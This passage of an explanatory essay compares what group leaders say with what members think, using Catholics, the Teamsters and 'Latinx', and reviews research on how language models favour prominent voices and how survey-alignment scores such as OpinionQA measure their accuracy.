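A likely reason for the overall pattern is that conservative voters contacted their legislators more often. Legislators who judged opinion from their mail and phone calls would then overestimate how conservative their voters were, even if they listened to everyone who contacted them.

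Later researchers agree that elites misjudge the public but disagree about the direction. A study of politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also found that most overestimated how right-wing citizens were. But the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, an interview with the political scientist Alexander Furnas, reports that elites of all kinds overestimate how much the public agrees with them. If so, a liberal lobbyist would think voters are more liberal than they are.

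*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) reports a different mistake, which is that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The paper attributes this mainly to stereotypes of the public, and less to elites assuming that others share their views. Its data came from seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign-policy elites, 13,687 members of the public and 24 questions.

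These results are compatible if the cause varies with the subject. A legislator hears from voters about guns and taxes, but few write about the United Nations, so the legislator may rely more on stereotypes of what voters think about it. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* examines two causes, unequal contact with voters and personal bias. When researchers encouraged officials not to assume that voters agreed with them, the officials were less likely to overestimate support for their own favoured policies, but no better at identifying which side had the majority.

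All this research concerns politicians and officials. Bishops or union presidents may know their members better, but they have less reason to where members can't vote them out. Their estimates of member opinion deserve about as much trust as a politician's until someone checks them against a survey.

### Catholics on contraception and abortion

The Catholic Church's teaching is easy to look up, and Pew regularly surveys American Catholics. *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (Tevington and Smith, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,787 American Catholics. The Church rejects each proposal below.

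| The Church should... | All Catholics | Attend Mass at least weekly | Attend a few times a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow Catholics to use birth control | 84% | 72% | 92% |
| Allow couples to use in vitro fertilisation | 83% | 71% | 90% |
| Allow women to become priests | 59% | 41% | 70% |
| Recognise the marriages of gay and lesbian couples | 50% | 31% | 60% |

Disagreement with the Church on women priests and same-sex marriage comes partly from Catholics who hardly practise, since most weekly attenders side with the Church (56% and 66%). But nearly three-quarters of weekly attenders want the Church to allow contraception, as do majorities of men and women, of every age group and of both parties. A chatbot could define Catholics more or less strictly and still report that most American Catholics reject the ban on contraception.

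The wording makes the 84% a little uncertain. Pew asked about "birth control", which could include the natural methods that the Church permits. Tevington and Smith acknowledge that they gave up some theological precision to keep the questions simple. A few respondents may have had only natural methods in mind, but it is very unlikely that enough did to reverse the result. The question also asks what the Church should allow, and someone could think contraception morally wrong without wanting the Church to forbid it.

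The majority view on abortion among Catholics differs by Mass attendance. Mitchell reports that in Pew's January 2026 survey, 57% of Catholics said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 42% said it should be illegal. Older figures from a 2023 Pew survey show that 34% of weekly attenders supported legal abortion, compared with 68% of those who went monthly or less, according to WAMC's *6 in 10 U.S. Catholics are in favor of abortion rights* (2024). Catholic News Agency's *Pew data profiles demographics, beliefs, and practices of U.S. Catholics* reports a similar figure, 36%, for Mass attenders in Pew's larger 2023–24 study.

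Support for abortion access among observant Catholics may have fallen further since. Religion News Service's *Most US adults still support abortion access, despite declines for some Christians* reports that support among white Catholics who attend church weekly dropped from 37% in 2024 to 29% in 2025 in surveys by the Public Religion Research Institute. These figures cover only white Catholics and come from a different pollster, so they can't simply be added to Pew's series.

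On abortion, too, the official position and the survey question don't quite match. The Church's catechism calls direct abortion "gravely contrary to the moral law", while Pew Research Center asks whether abortion should be legal. A Catholic can think abortion gravely wrong and still want it to be legal in some cases. But the Church also wants the law to protect the unborn, and few Catholics go as far as it does. Pew's *10 facts about U.S. Catholics* shows that only 13% of Catholics in the 2023–24 study said abortion should be illegal in all cases.

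These figures compare members' opinions with an official position. Pew didn't interview bishops, so the surveys don't show how far the bishops' private opinions differ from those of other Catholics.

### The Teamsters in 2024

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a North American union with 1.3 million members, many of them drivers and warehouse workers. Before the 2024 presidential election, the Teamsters (2024) polled their members in three ways and published the results.

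| | Straw polls | Electronic poll | Phone poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 April to 3 July | 24 July to 15 September | 9 to 15 September |
| Participants | 12,041 | 35,867 | 900 |
| How members took part | Mostly at union meetings | Open to all US members | Random selection from members registered to vote |
| Question | Whom should the union endorse? | Whom should the union endorse? | Whom are you most likely to vote for? |
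| Democrat | Biden 44.3% | Harris 34.0% | Harris 31.0% |
| Trump | 36.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |

The phone poll is the best evidence of member opinion, although it is the smallest of these polls. Members at the meetings and in the electronic poll chose to take part, and they made up about 1% and 3% of the union, respectively. The phone poll sampled 900 members, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, far too small to explain Trump's 27-point lead.

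The straw polls probably overrepresented active members, who come to meetings. They also took place before Joe Biden withdrew, so some of the difference could reflect the change of candidate or a real shift in opinion. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

The phone poll has a different weakness, because it asked about voting, not endorsement. A driver who planned to vote for Trump might still have wanted the union to stay neutral, but a Teamsters press release reported the 58% as support for endorsing him. The mistake may not have changed much, since the electronic poll did ask about endorsement and gave nearly the same result.

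The union's national board then endorsed nobody, by a vote of 14 to 3 according to a union vice president quoted in E&E News' *Teamsters skip presidential endorsement amid member support for Trump*. In their announcement, the Teamsters said neither candidate had made firm enough commitments, such as a promise to respect members' right to strike. They added that Harris lacked majority support among members and Trump lacked "universal support". This set a much higher bar for Trump, whom a majority had chosen in both later polls.

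Several regional Teamsters bodies endorsed Harris. They included joint councils, which are regional groupings of local unions, in Michigan, Wisconsin and the West (Bay News 9, 2024) and the council based in Minneapolis (CBS News). The Pennsylvania Conference of Teamsters, which has 95,000 members, also endorsed her (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The union's polls include results for members in these areas.

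| Body that endorsed Harris | Straw polls, Biden–Trump | Electronic poll, Harris–Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Council 39, Wisconsin | 69.4–17.6 | 38.0–57.0 |
| Joint Council 32, Minneapolis | 46.7–26.0 | 35.9–56.2 |
| Joint Council 7, Oakland | 47.7–33.9 | 42.2–51.8 |
| Joint Council 42, southern California | 50.8–23.8 | 43.8–49.6 |
| Pennsylvania Conference (figures for the state) | 43.3–42.4 | 31.4–65.3 |

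The regional leaders agreed with the members who came to meetings and disagreed with those who answered the electronic poll. They may have misjudged their members, or they may have known the results and endorsed Harris because they thought she would be better for the union. Harris had promised to sign a bill that would strengthen unions, and Trump wouldn't promise to veto a national "right to work" law, which would weaken them. The president of the Minneapolis council praised Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, for joining picket lines.

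In 2024, the national Teamsters union officially backed no presidential candidate, some regional bodies backed Harris, and most members in the two later polls backed Trump. So "the Teamsters backed Harris", "the Teamsters backed Trump" and "the Teamsters backed nobody" each had some support. A model that found only a headline about the Wisconsin endorsement could easily report that Wisconsin's Teamsters preferred Harris, even though those in the electronic poll preferred Trump by 19 points.

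### "Latinx" and the people it describes

"Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". Some activists, academics and politicians adopted it because Spanish normally uses the masculine form for a mixed group and neither "Latino" nor "Latina" suits nonbinary people.

Few Hispanic adults in the United States use "Latinx" to describe themselves. A 2019 Pew survey found that 23% had heard of the term and 3% used it. Use was highest among young women, at 14% of those aged 18 to 29. By 2023, 47% of Hispanic adults had heard of the term, but only 4% used it.

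Most of the other 96% hadn't rejected the word. In 2023, more than half of Hispanic adults had never heard of it. Of those who had, 75% said people shouldn't use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, which is about 35% of all Hispanic adults.

Pew didn't survey the staff of advocacy groups, so its figures cover only members' views. Leaders didn't all agree either. In 2021 the president of the League of United Latin American Citizens, one of the oldest Latino civil-rights organisations, told its staff to stop using "Latinx" in official communications. A chatbot that treated "Latinx" as the advocates' choice and "Latino" as the members' would misdescribe some advocates.

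Most Hispanic Americans don't choose the name "Latinx". In the 2023 survey, about half preferred "Hispanic" and a little under a third preferred "Latino". Supporters of "Latinx" can reply that a small minority may need a word that the majority doesn't, which is a reasonable argument for using it for people who prefer it.

### Where leaders and members agree

On some questions, a leader's statement is a good guide to what most members think. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest evangelical denomination in the United States, has opposed legal abortion in resolutions since 1980. Its members are mostly white, and Mitchell reports that 74% of white evangelical Protestants think abortion should be illegal in all or most cases.

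Leaders and members agree less on the details. In 2021 the convention called for abolishing abortion without exceptions, while Pew's category for people who want abortion to be illegal in "all or most cases" includes some who would allow it after rape. The statement "evangelicals oppose abortion" also leaves out a large minority, the 24% of white evangelicals who want abortion to be legal in all or most cases.

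### Why gaps arise

People who seek office in a group usually care more about its causes than ordinary members do. Someone who gives up evenings to run a union branch probably has firmer opinions about labour law than a driver who joined because the job required it. Members who attend meetings are also self-selected, which may be why the Teamsters' straw polls differed so much from the phone poll.

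The political scientist John May proposed in 1973 that a party's middle-ranking activists hold more extreme views than its top leaders or ordinary supporters. He argued that ordinary supporters care less and that top leaders moderate their views to win elections. Later tests gave mixed results, and Pippa Norris found in 1995 that the pattern didn't hold in British parties. If a group does fit May's pattern, its president's views may be closer to the members' views than those of the activists who claim to speak for them.

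Leaders also have different information from members. A union official may have read a labour bill that most members have never heard of, and members might agree with the official if they read it too. Lack of information is a less convincing explanation for Catholics who disagree with the Church on abortion. Pew's *Half of Catholic Mass attenders say their clergy recently spoke about abortion* reported in April 2026 that 49% of Catholics who attend Mass at least monthly had recently heard clergy speak about the subject. The finding doesn't show whether hearing a priest changes anyone's mind, since people who already agree with the Church may attend more.

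Leaders' duties can make their public statements differ from their members' views, and sometimes from their own. A bishop has promised to teach Catholic doctrine and can lose his position if he publicly rejects it. The Teamsters' president represented supporters of both candidates and had to work with whoever won the election, so he had a reason not to endorse either, even though most polled members preferred Trump.

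Money can also draw a leader's attention away from members. A group funded by dues loses income when members leave, while one funded by foundation grants has to satisfy the foundations first. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in 2019 that senior congressional aides misjudged opinion in their districts, and that those with more contact with business groups were less accurate. This doesn't prove that the contact caused the errors, since aides who already misjudge voters may be more willing to meet lobbyists.

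The gap between leaders' and members' views can also be small because people who disagree have left the group. If Catholics who reject the Church's teaching stop calling themselves Catholic, they are no longer counted in surveys of Catholics. Leaders and members would then appear to agree more, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### When the leader's statement is the right answer

If a woman asks a chatbot whether the Catholic Church permits her to take the pill as a contraceptive, the answer is no, even though 84% of American Catholics want the Church to allow birth control.

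When a question is about what an organisation has done or its official policy, the organisation's own decisions and statements are the right source. The board's decision establishes which candidate, if any, the Teamsters endorsed nationally in 2024; a poll in which most members preferred Trump does not. Similarly, a medical association's published statement is enough to establish its policy on a drug, even if many doctors disagree with it.

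Leaders are often the best guide to what a group will do next, because they make many of its decisions. A company that wants to know whether the Teamsters will fight a new warehouse rule should listen to the union's president before it looks at a survey of drivers. But Teamsters vote on whether to accept a contract, so to predict the result, the company needs to know what the drivers think of the offer as well as what the president will recommend.

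## How a language model comes to favour some voices over others

A chatbot can report what drivers think of a contract only if their opinions appear in its training text or search results. Often those sources contain far more from union officers than from drivers. Some voices gain prominence at each step between the training text and the finished answer.

### Who fills the training text

Training text over-represents words that other people copy, as well as people who write a lot. The Vatican posts encyclicals and the catechism free in several languages, and parish websites, newspapers and the Church's critics copy passages from them. The official teaching on contraception therefore appears in the training text many times in nearly the same words. Catholics who disagree with it each word their objections differently, and some never write them down.

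A model also learns about people from what others write about them. An article attacking Janet Smith's defence of *Humanae Vitae* still gives the model another example of her name near the word "contraception". This favours people whom journalists already quote, and it means that a model learns about some groups mainly from outsiders.

Quotations also spread from one news outlet to another. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traces them through Russian news and finds that state-controlled media influenced even independent outlets. It estimates that this influence accounted for about a quarter of the quotations that the radio station Echo of Moscow ran after state media had used them. A model trained on the station's website would learn some quotations chosen by state media from a source that looked independent.

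Price and access also affect which voices a model favours. Many newspapers charge readers or block the programs that collect text for AI companies. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites do this more often than sites that carry misinformation. An organisation that wants to persuade people has good reason to leave its pages open.

### A government as publisher

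The clearest evidence that an organised publisher can change a model's answers concerns governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China.

They first collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government, and another 198,872 from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text made for training models, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, which is only 1.64% of them but roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term.

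Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from sites where little would indicate that the government wrote the text.

To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

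Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese version of the question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. When the question wasn't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by guessing.

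The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. In countries where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. The commercial models in these studies are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

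The differences between languages could also arise because people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the government does. The training experiment avoids this problem, because scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese text. But a small model trained on little Chinese text is easy to influence, and only the companies know how closely the experiment resembles their own training. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

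They also studied how models describe governments, not how models report what Chinese people think. A model trained on scripted articles might well present the government's position as the public's, but that would need a separate test.

Waight and colleagues extend their argument to other large institutions, including interest groups and religious denominations. They expect the influence to be strongest where an institution:

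- produces a large amount of a particular kind of text
- phrases its key ideas consistently
- uses a language that is scarce in training text and spoken mainly in one country.

In a smaller test on national vaccination schedules, they found signs that health authorities influence models in a similar way.

The Catholic Church easily meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third in English, where pollsters and dissenting theologians have also published a great deal about contraception. Jehovah's Witnesses may come closer to meeting all three in some places. Their organisation publishes in more than 1,000 languages, and researchers building translation software have used its magazines for languages with little other text online. A model asked in one of these languages what Christians believe might draw heavily on the Witnesses, who are a small minority of Christians. This is a guess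 that researchers could check.

### The language of the question

A model may have learned about several rival figures and still mention only some of them. Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Same question, different history* (June 2026), using 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something. They asked 11 models questions in 12 languages and recorded whom each of the 75,896 answers named.

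| Claimant | Dispute | Claimant's language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
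| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

The most famous claimants, including Alexander Graham Bell and Guglielmo Marconi, stayed at about 98 to 100% whatever the language. Less famous claimants gained when the question was in their own language. Answers in a claimant's language were slightly shorter than the others, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

Guey and colleagues estimated that asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that person by 80%, after allowing for answer length, fame and other factors. A claimant whom models named in half of their answers to questions in other languages would therefore be named in about 64% of answers to questions in the claimant's own language.

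The cause is less clear. The effect hardly shrank when the researchers took account of the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, which is some evidence against the natural explanation that Russian text contains more about Popov. But Wikipedia is a crude measure, since it leaves out the schoolbooks and news stories that may matter more. The models also nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it.

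*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models rate political figures and finds that the ratings vary with the region where the developer is based, as well as with language. The two influences are hard to separate, because a Russian developer, for example, is likely to train on more Russian text.

Models presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor in only 4.6% of their answers, but in 23.6% of those about insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. They did this more often when the question named no one (11.2%) than when it named two claimants (3.1%).

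Nahdlatul Ulama is an Indonesian Muslim organisation with tens of millions of followers. If models treat religious bodies as they treat inventors, they will say less about it when asked in English what Muslims believe than when asked in Indonesian. Naming the organisation in the question would probably get it into the answer, but the Hindu student writing an essay may never have heard of it.

### Prestige

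Authority bias means preferring a claim or source because of its prestige, regardless of its content. The experiments below measure it with exam questions and academic papers. They don't test how models treat people who speak for communities.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line to some questions saying that a person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, this person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

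A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while a wrong hint from a physician lowered it by 36 points. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more confident in its answers.

Giving more weight to a physician is reasonable for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong, and the physician's correct hints raised its accuracy by 38 points. But rank is a worse guide to a group's opinions than to medicine, since a bishop may not know how many Catholics use the contraceptive pill. A model that has learned to favour the senior person could also do so on questions where rank doesn't help.

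*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether prestige changes which source a model picks. The researchers gave eight models a research question and ten computer-science papers, and asked for the best one. Each paper came with its title, abstract, authors, citation count and place of publication. The researchers then swapped the prestige details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, left the titles and abstracts unchanged, and asked again.

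| Instruction to the model | Choices that changed after the swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Ignore fame, institutions and citations | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The models changed their choice more often than they mentioned prestige in their explanations, and the gap widened when the researchers told them to ignore prestige. The strictest instruction removed about three-quarters of the mentions but less than a third of the changes. Checking only the explanations would therefore make that instruction seem much more effective than it was.

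These percentages probably overstate the effect of prestige. The models ran at their default settings, at which they can choose differently when given the same prompt, so some of the changes may be random. In another version of the test, the researchers gave a middling paper an impressive record. The models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, barely more than the 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

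Better evidence is that top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own credentials and 32.5% after the swap, although their abstracts hadn't changed. Random variation wouldn't consistently lower the share for the same papers.

The three commercial models changed their choices less often than most of the small open ones. Across all instructions, the rate was 22.4% for GPT-5.4 and 63.2% for Llama 3.1. But the milder instruction to ignore prestige slightly raised the rate in all three commercial models. A company that tells its chatbot not to favour famous Catholics should therefore test whether the instruction has the intended effect.

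### Which sources a search brings in

Feedback training can also shift a model's opinions, but web search more directly affects whose words an assistant uses. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 366,087 citations from conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

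Reuters accounted for 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press for 12.2%. The most-cited news site was *indiatimes.com* for Google and the BBC for Perplexity, so the choice of assistant affects whose reporting a user sees. Several of the outlets OpenAI cited most, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and *Time*, had licensing deals with the company. These deals may explain part of the pattern, though Yang's data can't show how much.

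Users gave the companies little reason to cite a wider range of views. When Yang looked at which of two answers people preferred, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources detectably affected their choice.

In an October 2026 study, Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with the number of visits that news sites receive. The study covers 77 countries and seven AI systems, and uses a standard measure of concentration:

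concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one outlet's percentage share of the total, so the result is 10,000 if a single outlet has everything and close to zero if thousands share it equally. If four outlets receive 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country's visits, the squares of their shares add up to 3,000. If an AI system gives the same outlets 60, 25, 10 and 5% of its citations, the result is 4,350, so the citations are 1.45 times as concentrated as the visits.

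For the five systems with the best data, the typical ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. The systems also tended to agree with one another more than with the public. The outlet they cited most matched the one people visited most in only 21 of 76 countries.

Some of this is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources. Carragher treats the AI results as hypotheses for later studies to test. The results also concern outlets rather than the people they quote, and one Reuters story can quote both a bishop and a parishioner. It is more likely that a few newsrooms' choices of whom to quote affect a very large number of answers.

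When people asked language models questions in their country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference.

State outlets' share of own-language citations was almost the same as their share of visits, while commercial outlets of similar size received only about 60% of the citations expected from their visits. This could be because commercial publishers charge for their pages or block AI companies and state media don't, although Carragher didn't test that explanation.

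Some of the pages that assistants cite may have been written by a model. In their May 2026 audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and the questions weren't about what groups believe.

An AI-generated page titled "What evangelicals believe" would be a poor source, because it may repeat an earlier model's choice of voices. If an assistant cites both the page and a newspaper, it appears to have two independent sources, but the page may just paraphrase the newspaper.

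### Counting whom models name

No published study seems to count which people and bodies models name when someone asks what a community believes. The idea that models favour prominent spokespeople therefore rests on an analogy with governments, inventors, papers and news outlets. The closest evidence is a 2025 audit by Daniele Barolo and colleagues, which Jinadu and colleagues cite. In it, models asked to name leading physicists favoured senior, highly cited ones. But the models were choosing experts in physics, not people to describe what physicists think.

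Tests of how models handle religion measure things other than whose voice a model favours. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), for example, records only whether an answer mentions religion, so an answer that quotes the pope would get the same score as one that quotes a survey of Catholics.

Two tests on Islam come closer, because they cover more than one authority within a community. The four main Sunni schools of law disagree, for example, about whether Muslims must pray the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'i school considers this a duty of the community, the Hanbali school considers it a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school only recommends it. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions to detect whether a model favours one school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) uses 960 questions and answers in English and Arabic to test whether models can follow the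 school a user names. Both concern legal rulings, so neither can show whether a model quotes a famous scholar, a national council or ordinary Muslims.

A direct test would start with groups whose leaders and members are known to differ, such as Catholics on contraception and the Teamsters on the 2024 election. Researchers would ask several models what each group believes, using varied wording and several languages, and repeat every question with search on and off. Human coders would record each person, organisation and survey mentioned in the answers, and whether the answer presents that voice as the group's own or only reports it.

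A count alone wouldn't show bias, since the pope *should* appear often in answers about Catholic teaching. The researchers would need to compare the names with a survey asking members who speaks for them, and the opinions in the answers with a survey of what members think. Finding out why a model favours certain voices would take further experiments that change one thing at a time:

- **Training text:** train an open model on documents about an invented denomination, and vary how many come from its leaders and how many from its members.
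- **Language:** ask the same question in different languages, but always require the answer in English.
- **Prestige:** give the model two opposing statements about what Catholics think, one from a bishop and one from a parishioner, then swap the speakers.
- **Search:** supply the same set of pages each time, but remove the most-cited outlet from half of the trials.

The prestige experiment would be the easiest to run, since it needs only a few hundred prompts and no access to a company's training data. Researchers would have to run each prompt many times to learn how much the answers vary by chance. If the model sided with the bishop whichever statement he made, authority bias would extend to spokespeople. If swapping the speakers made no difference, the experiments with physicians and academic papers would be a poor guide to how models choose a community's voice.

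## Measuring whether a model reports a group's opinions accurately

Researchers have often checked whether a model's account of a group's opinions matches a survey. They take a multiple-choice question that a pollster has asked the group and obtain the model's opinion distribution, meaning the share that falls on each answer. Then they measure how far that distribution is from the group's. They haven't yet counted whom models quote to represent a community.

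### The alignment score

The usual measure is the alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. It suits questions with ordered answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" is wrong, but one that predicts "not at all" is much further off. A measure based only on overlap would score both predictions the same.

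The alignment score therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everybody by one option counts as 1. The distance is easiest to calculate by comparing running totals. The model's shares below come from an illustration in *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), and the group is invented and splits evenly.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
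|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Group | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model, running total | 70% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Group, running total | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Gap between the totals | 45 | 40 | 23 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 108 percentage points, so the distance is 1.08. With four options the distance can't exceed 3, which it reaches when the model puts everything at one end and the whole group is at the other. The score for the question is

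score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1) = 1 − 1.08 / 3 = 0.64

and the model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 1 minus the gap between the model's "yes" share and the survey's. In Pew's 2025 survey, 84% of American Catholics wanted the Church to allow birth control. A model that put the figure at 70% would score 0.86, and one that put it at 100% would score 0.84. The scores are almost the same, although the second model leaves out every Catholic who agrees with the Church.

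### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced the score in 2023 along with OpinionQA, the dataset behind the Stanford HAI policy brief. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys, with the answers of 60 American groups. The researchers first asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions without mentioning any group, which tests the opinions a model expresses rather than its reports of other people's. Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

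Training on human feedback changed which groups the models' answers most resembled. Models trained only on web text were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberals and to people with more money and education. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A model like this can pick the most common answer among Democrats while giving almost no probability to the answers of Democrats who disagree.

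All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons, as well as frequent worshippers. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were 65 or over. This can't fully explain the poor match, because the models without feedback training also matched these groups badly.

Naming a group in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as a Democrat would, is closer to asking it to report that group's opinions. On 500 contentious questions, this improved most models' scores only modestly and by a similar amount for each group, so the groups they had matched worst still had lower scores than the others. These results are somewhat generous because the researchers tried three ways of naming the group and kept the best score for each question.

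Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. They tested one Anthropic model. Their scores can't be compared with OpinionQA's because they used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers.

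When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model's answers moved closer to those of Russians on average, but on some questions they overshot. In polling, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable. The model, answering for Russia, gave 73.9% for unacceptable and 0.5% for acceptable. In a written answer to the same question, it cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Its answers may have reflected church teaching rather than public opinion, although a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its answer.

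Durmus and colleagues also asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight newer models on ten countries and found that switching from English to the country's language raised the alignment score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. They used the survey's official translations, while Durmus and colleagues had a model translate the questions and native speakers check the results. The two studies also measured the models' opinions differently.

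### One letter or a list of percentages

Researchers commonly get an opinion distribution from a model in one of two ways. For a log-probability distribution, they tell the model to reply with a single letter, then record the probability it gives to A, B, C and D as its next word. For a verbalized distribution, they ask it to write out percentages, such as "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 15%, D: 10%". OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA used log-probabilities.

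In *Speak vs. Know* (October 2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared the two on World Values Survey questions by asking three open models to answer for each of 66 countries and regions.

| Model | Score from log-probabilities | Score from written percentages | Questions where the most likely answer differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 37.5% |
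| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 39.5% |

The written percentages scored higher than the log-probabilities for every model because their spread was closer to the survey's. The log-probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while the written percentages were spread slightly more evenly than real people's answers. The top choices from the two methods were about equally close to the survey's most common answer.

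The instructions explain some of this, because they required the model to answer as a typical respondent with one letter. Suppose a model has accurate information that 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no. Replying "yes" every time is then sensible, but a model certain to reply "yes" will score only 0.6, as if it had predicted that the whole country agreed.

On average, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a high score for written percentages shows what information a model has about a group, but not how it will answer as a member. They propose mixing the two distributions. In tests on other surveys, the mixture kept the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time but was somewhat less accurate about the group.

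That compromise makes sense for a company that wants a model to stand in for survey respondents. Someone who asks a chatbot what Mongolians think wants a report, and the written percentages are the more relevant test of that. But chatbots often answer such questions in prose without figures, and neither method shows whether a sentence that begins "Most Mongolians believe" would match the percentages the model could have written or the single letter it would have picked.

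### How a flat guess can score well

A high score can make a model look more accurate than it is, as happened with Mongolia. When the prompt named no country, OLMo's written percentages matched Mongolia's answers better than those of any other country except the United States, although its training text contained virtually no Mongolian. They matched because Mongolians' answers and OLMo's percentages were both spread almost evenly across the options.

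A flat guess, which gives every option the same share, scores 0.863 for Mongolia without any knowledge of the country. Its lowest possible score for any group is 0.5, which happens when everyone in the group picks the option at one end of the scale, while a confident guess can score zero.

A fairer comparison is to ask how much of the flat guess's error a model removes:

improvement = (model's score − flat guess's score) / (1 − flat guess's score)

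| | OLMo's score | Flat guess's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The scores for the United States and Mongolia are nearly identical, but OLMo removed far more of the error for the United States.

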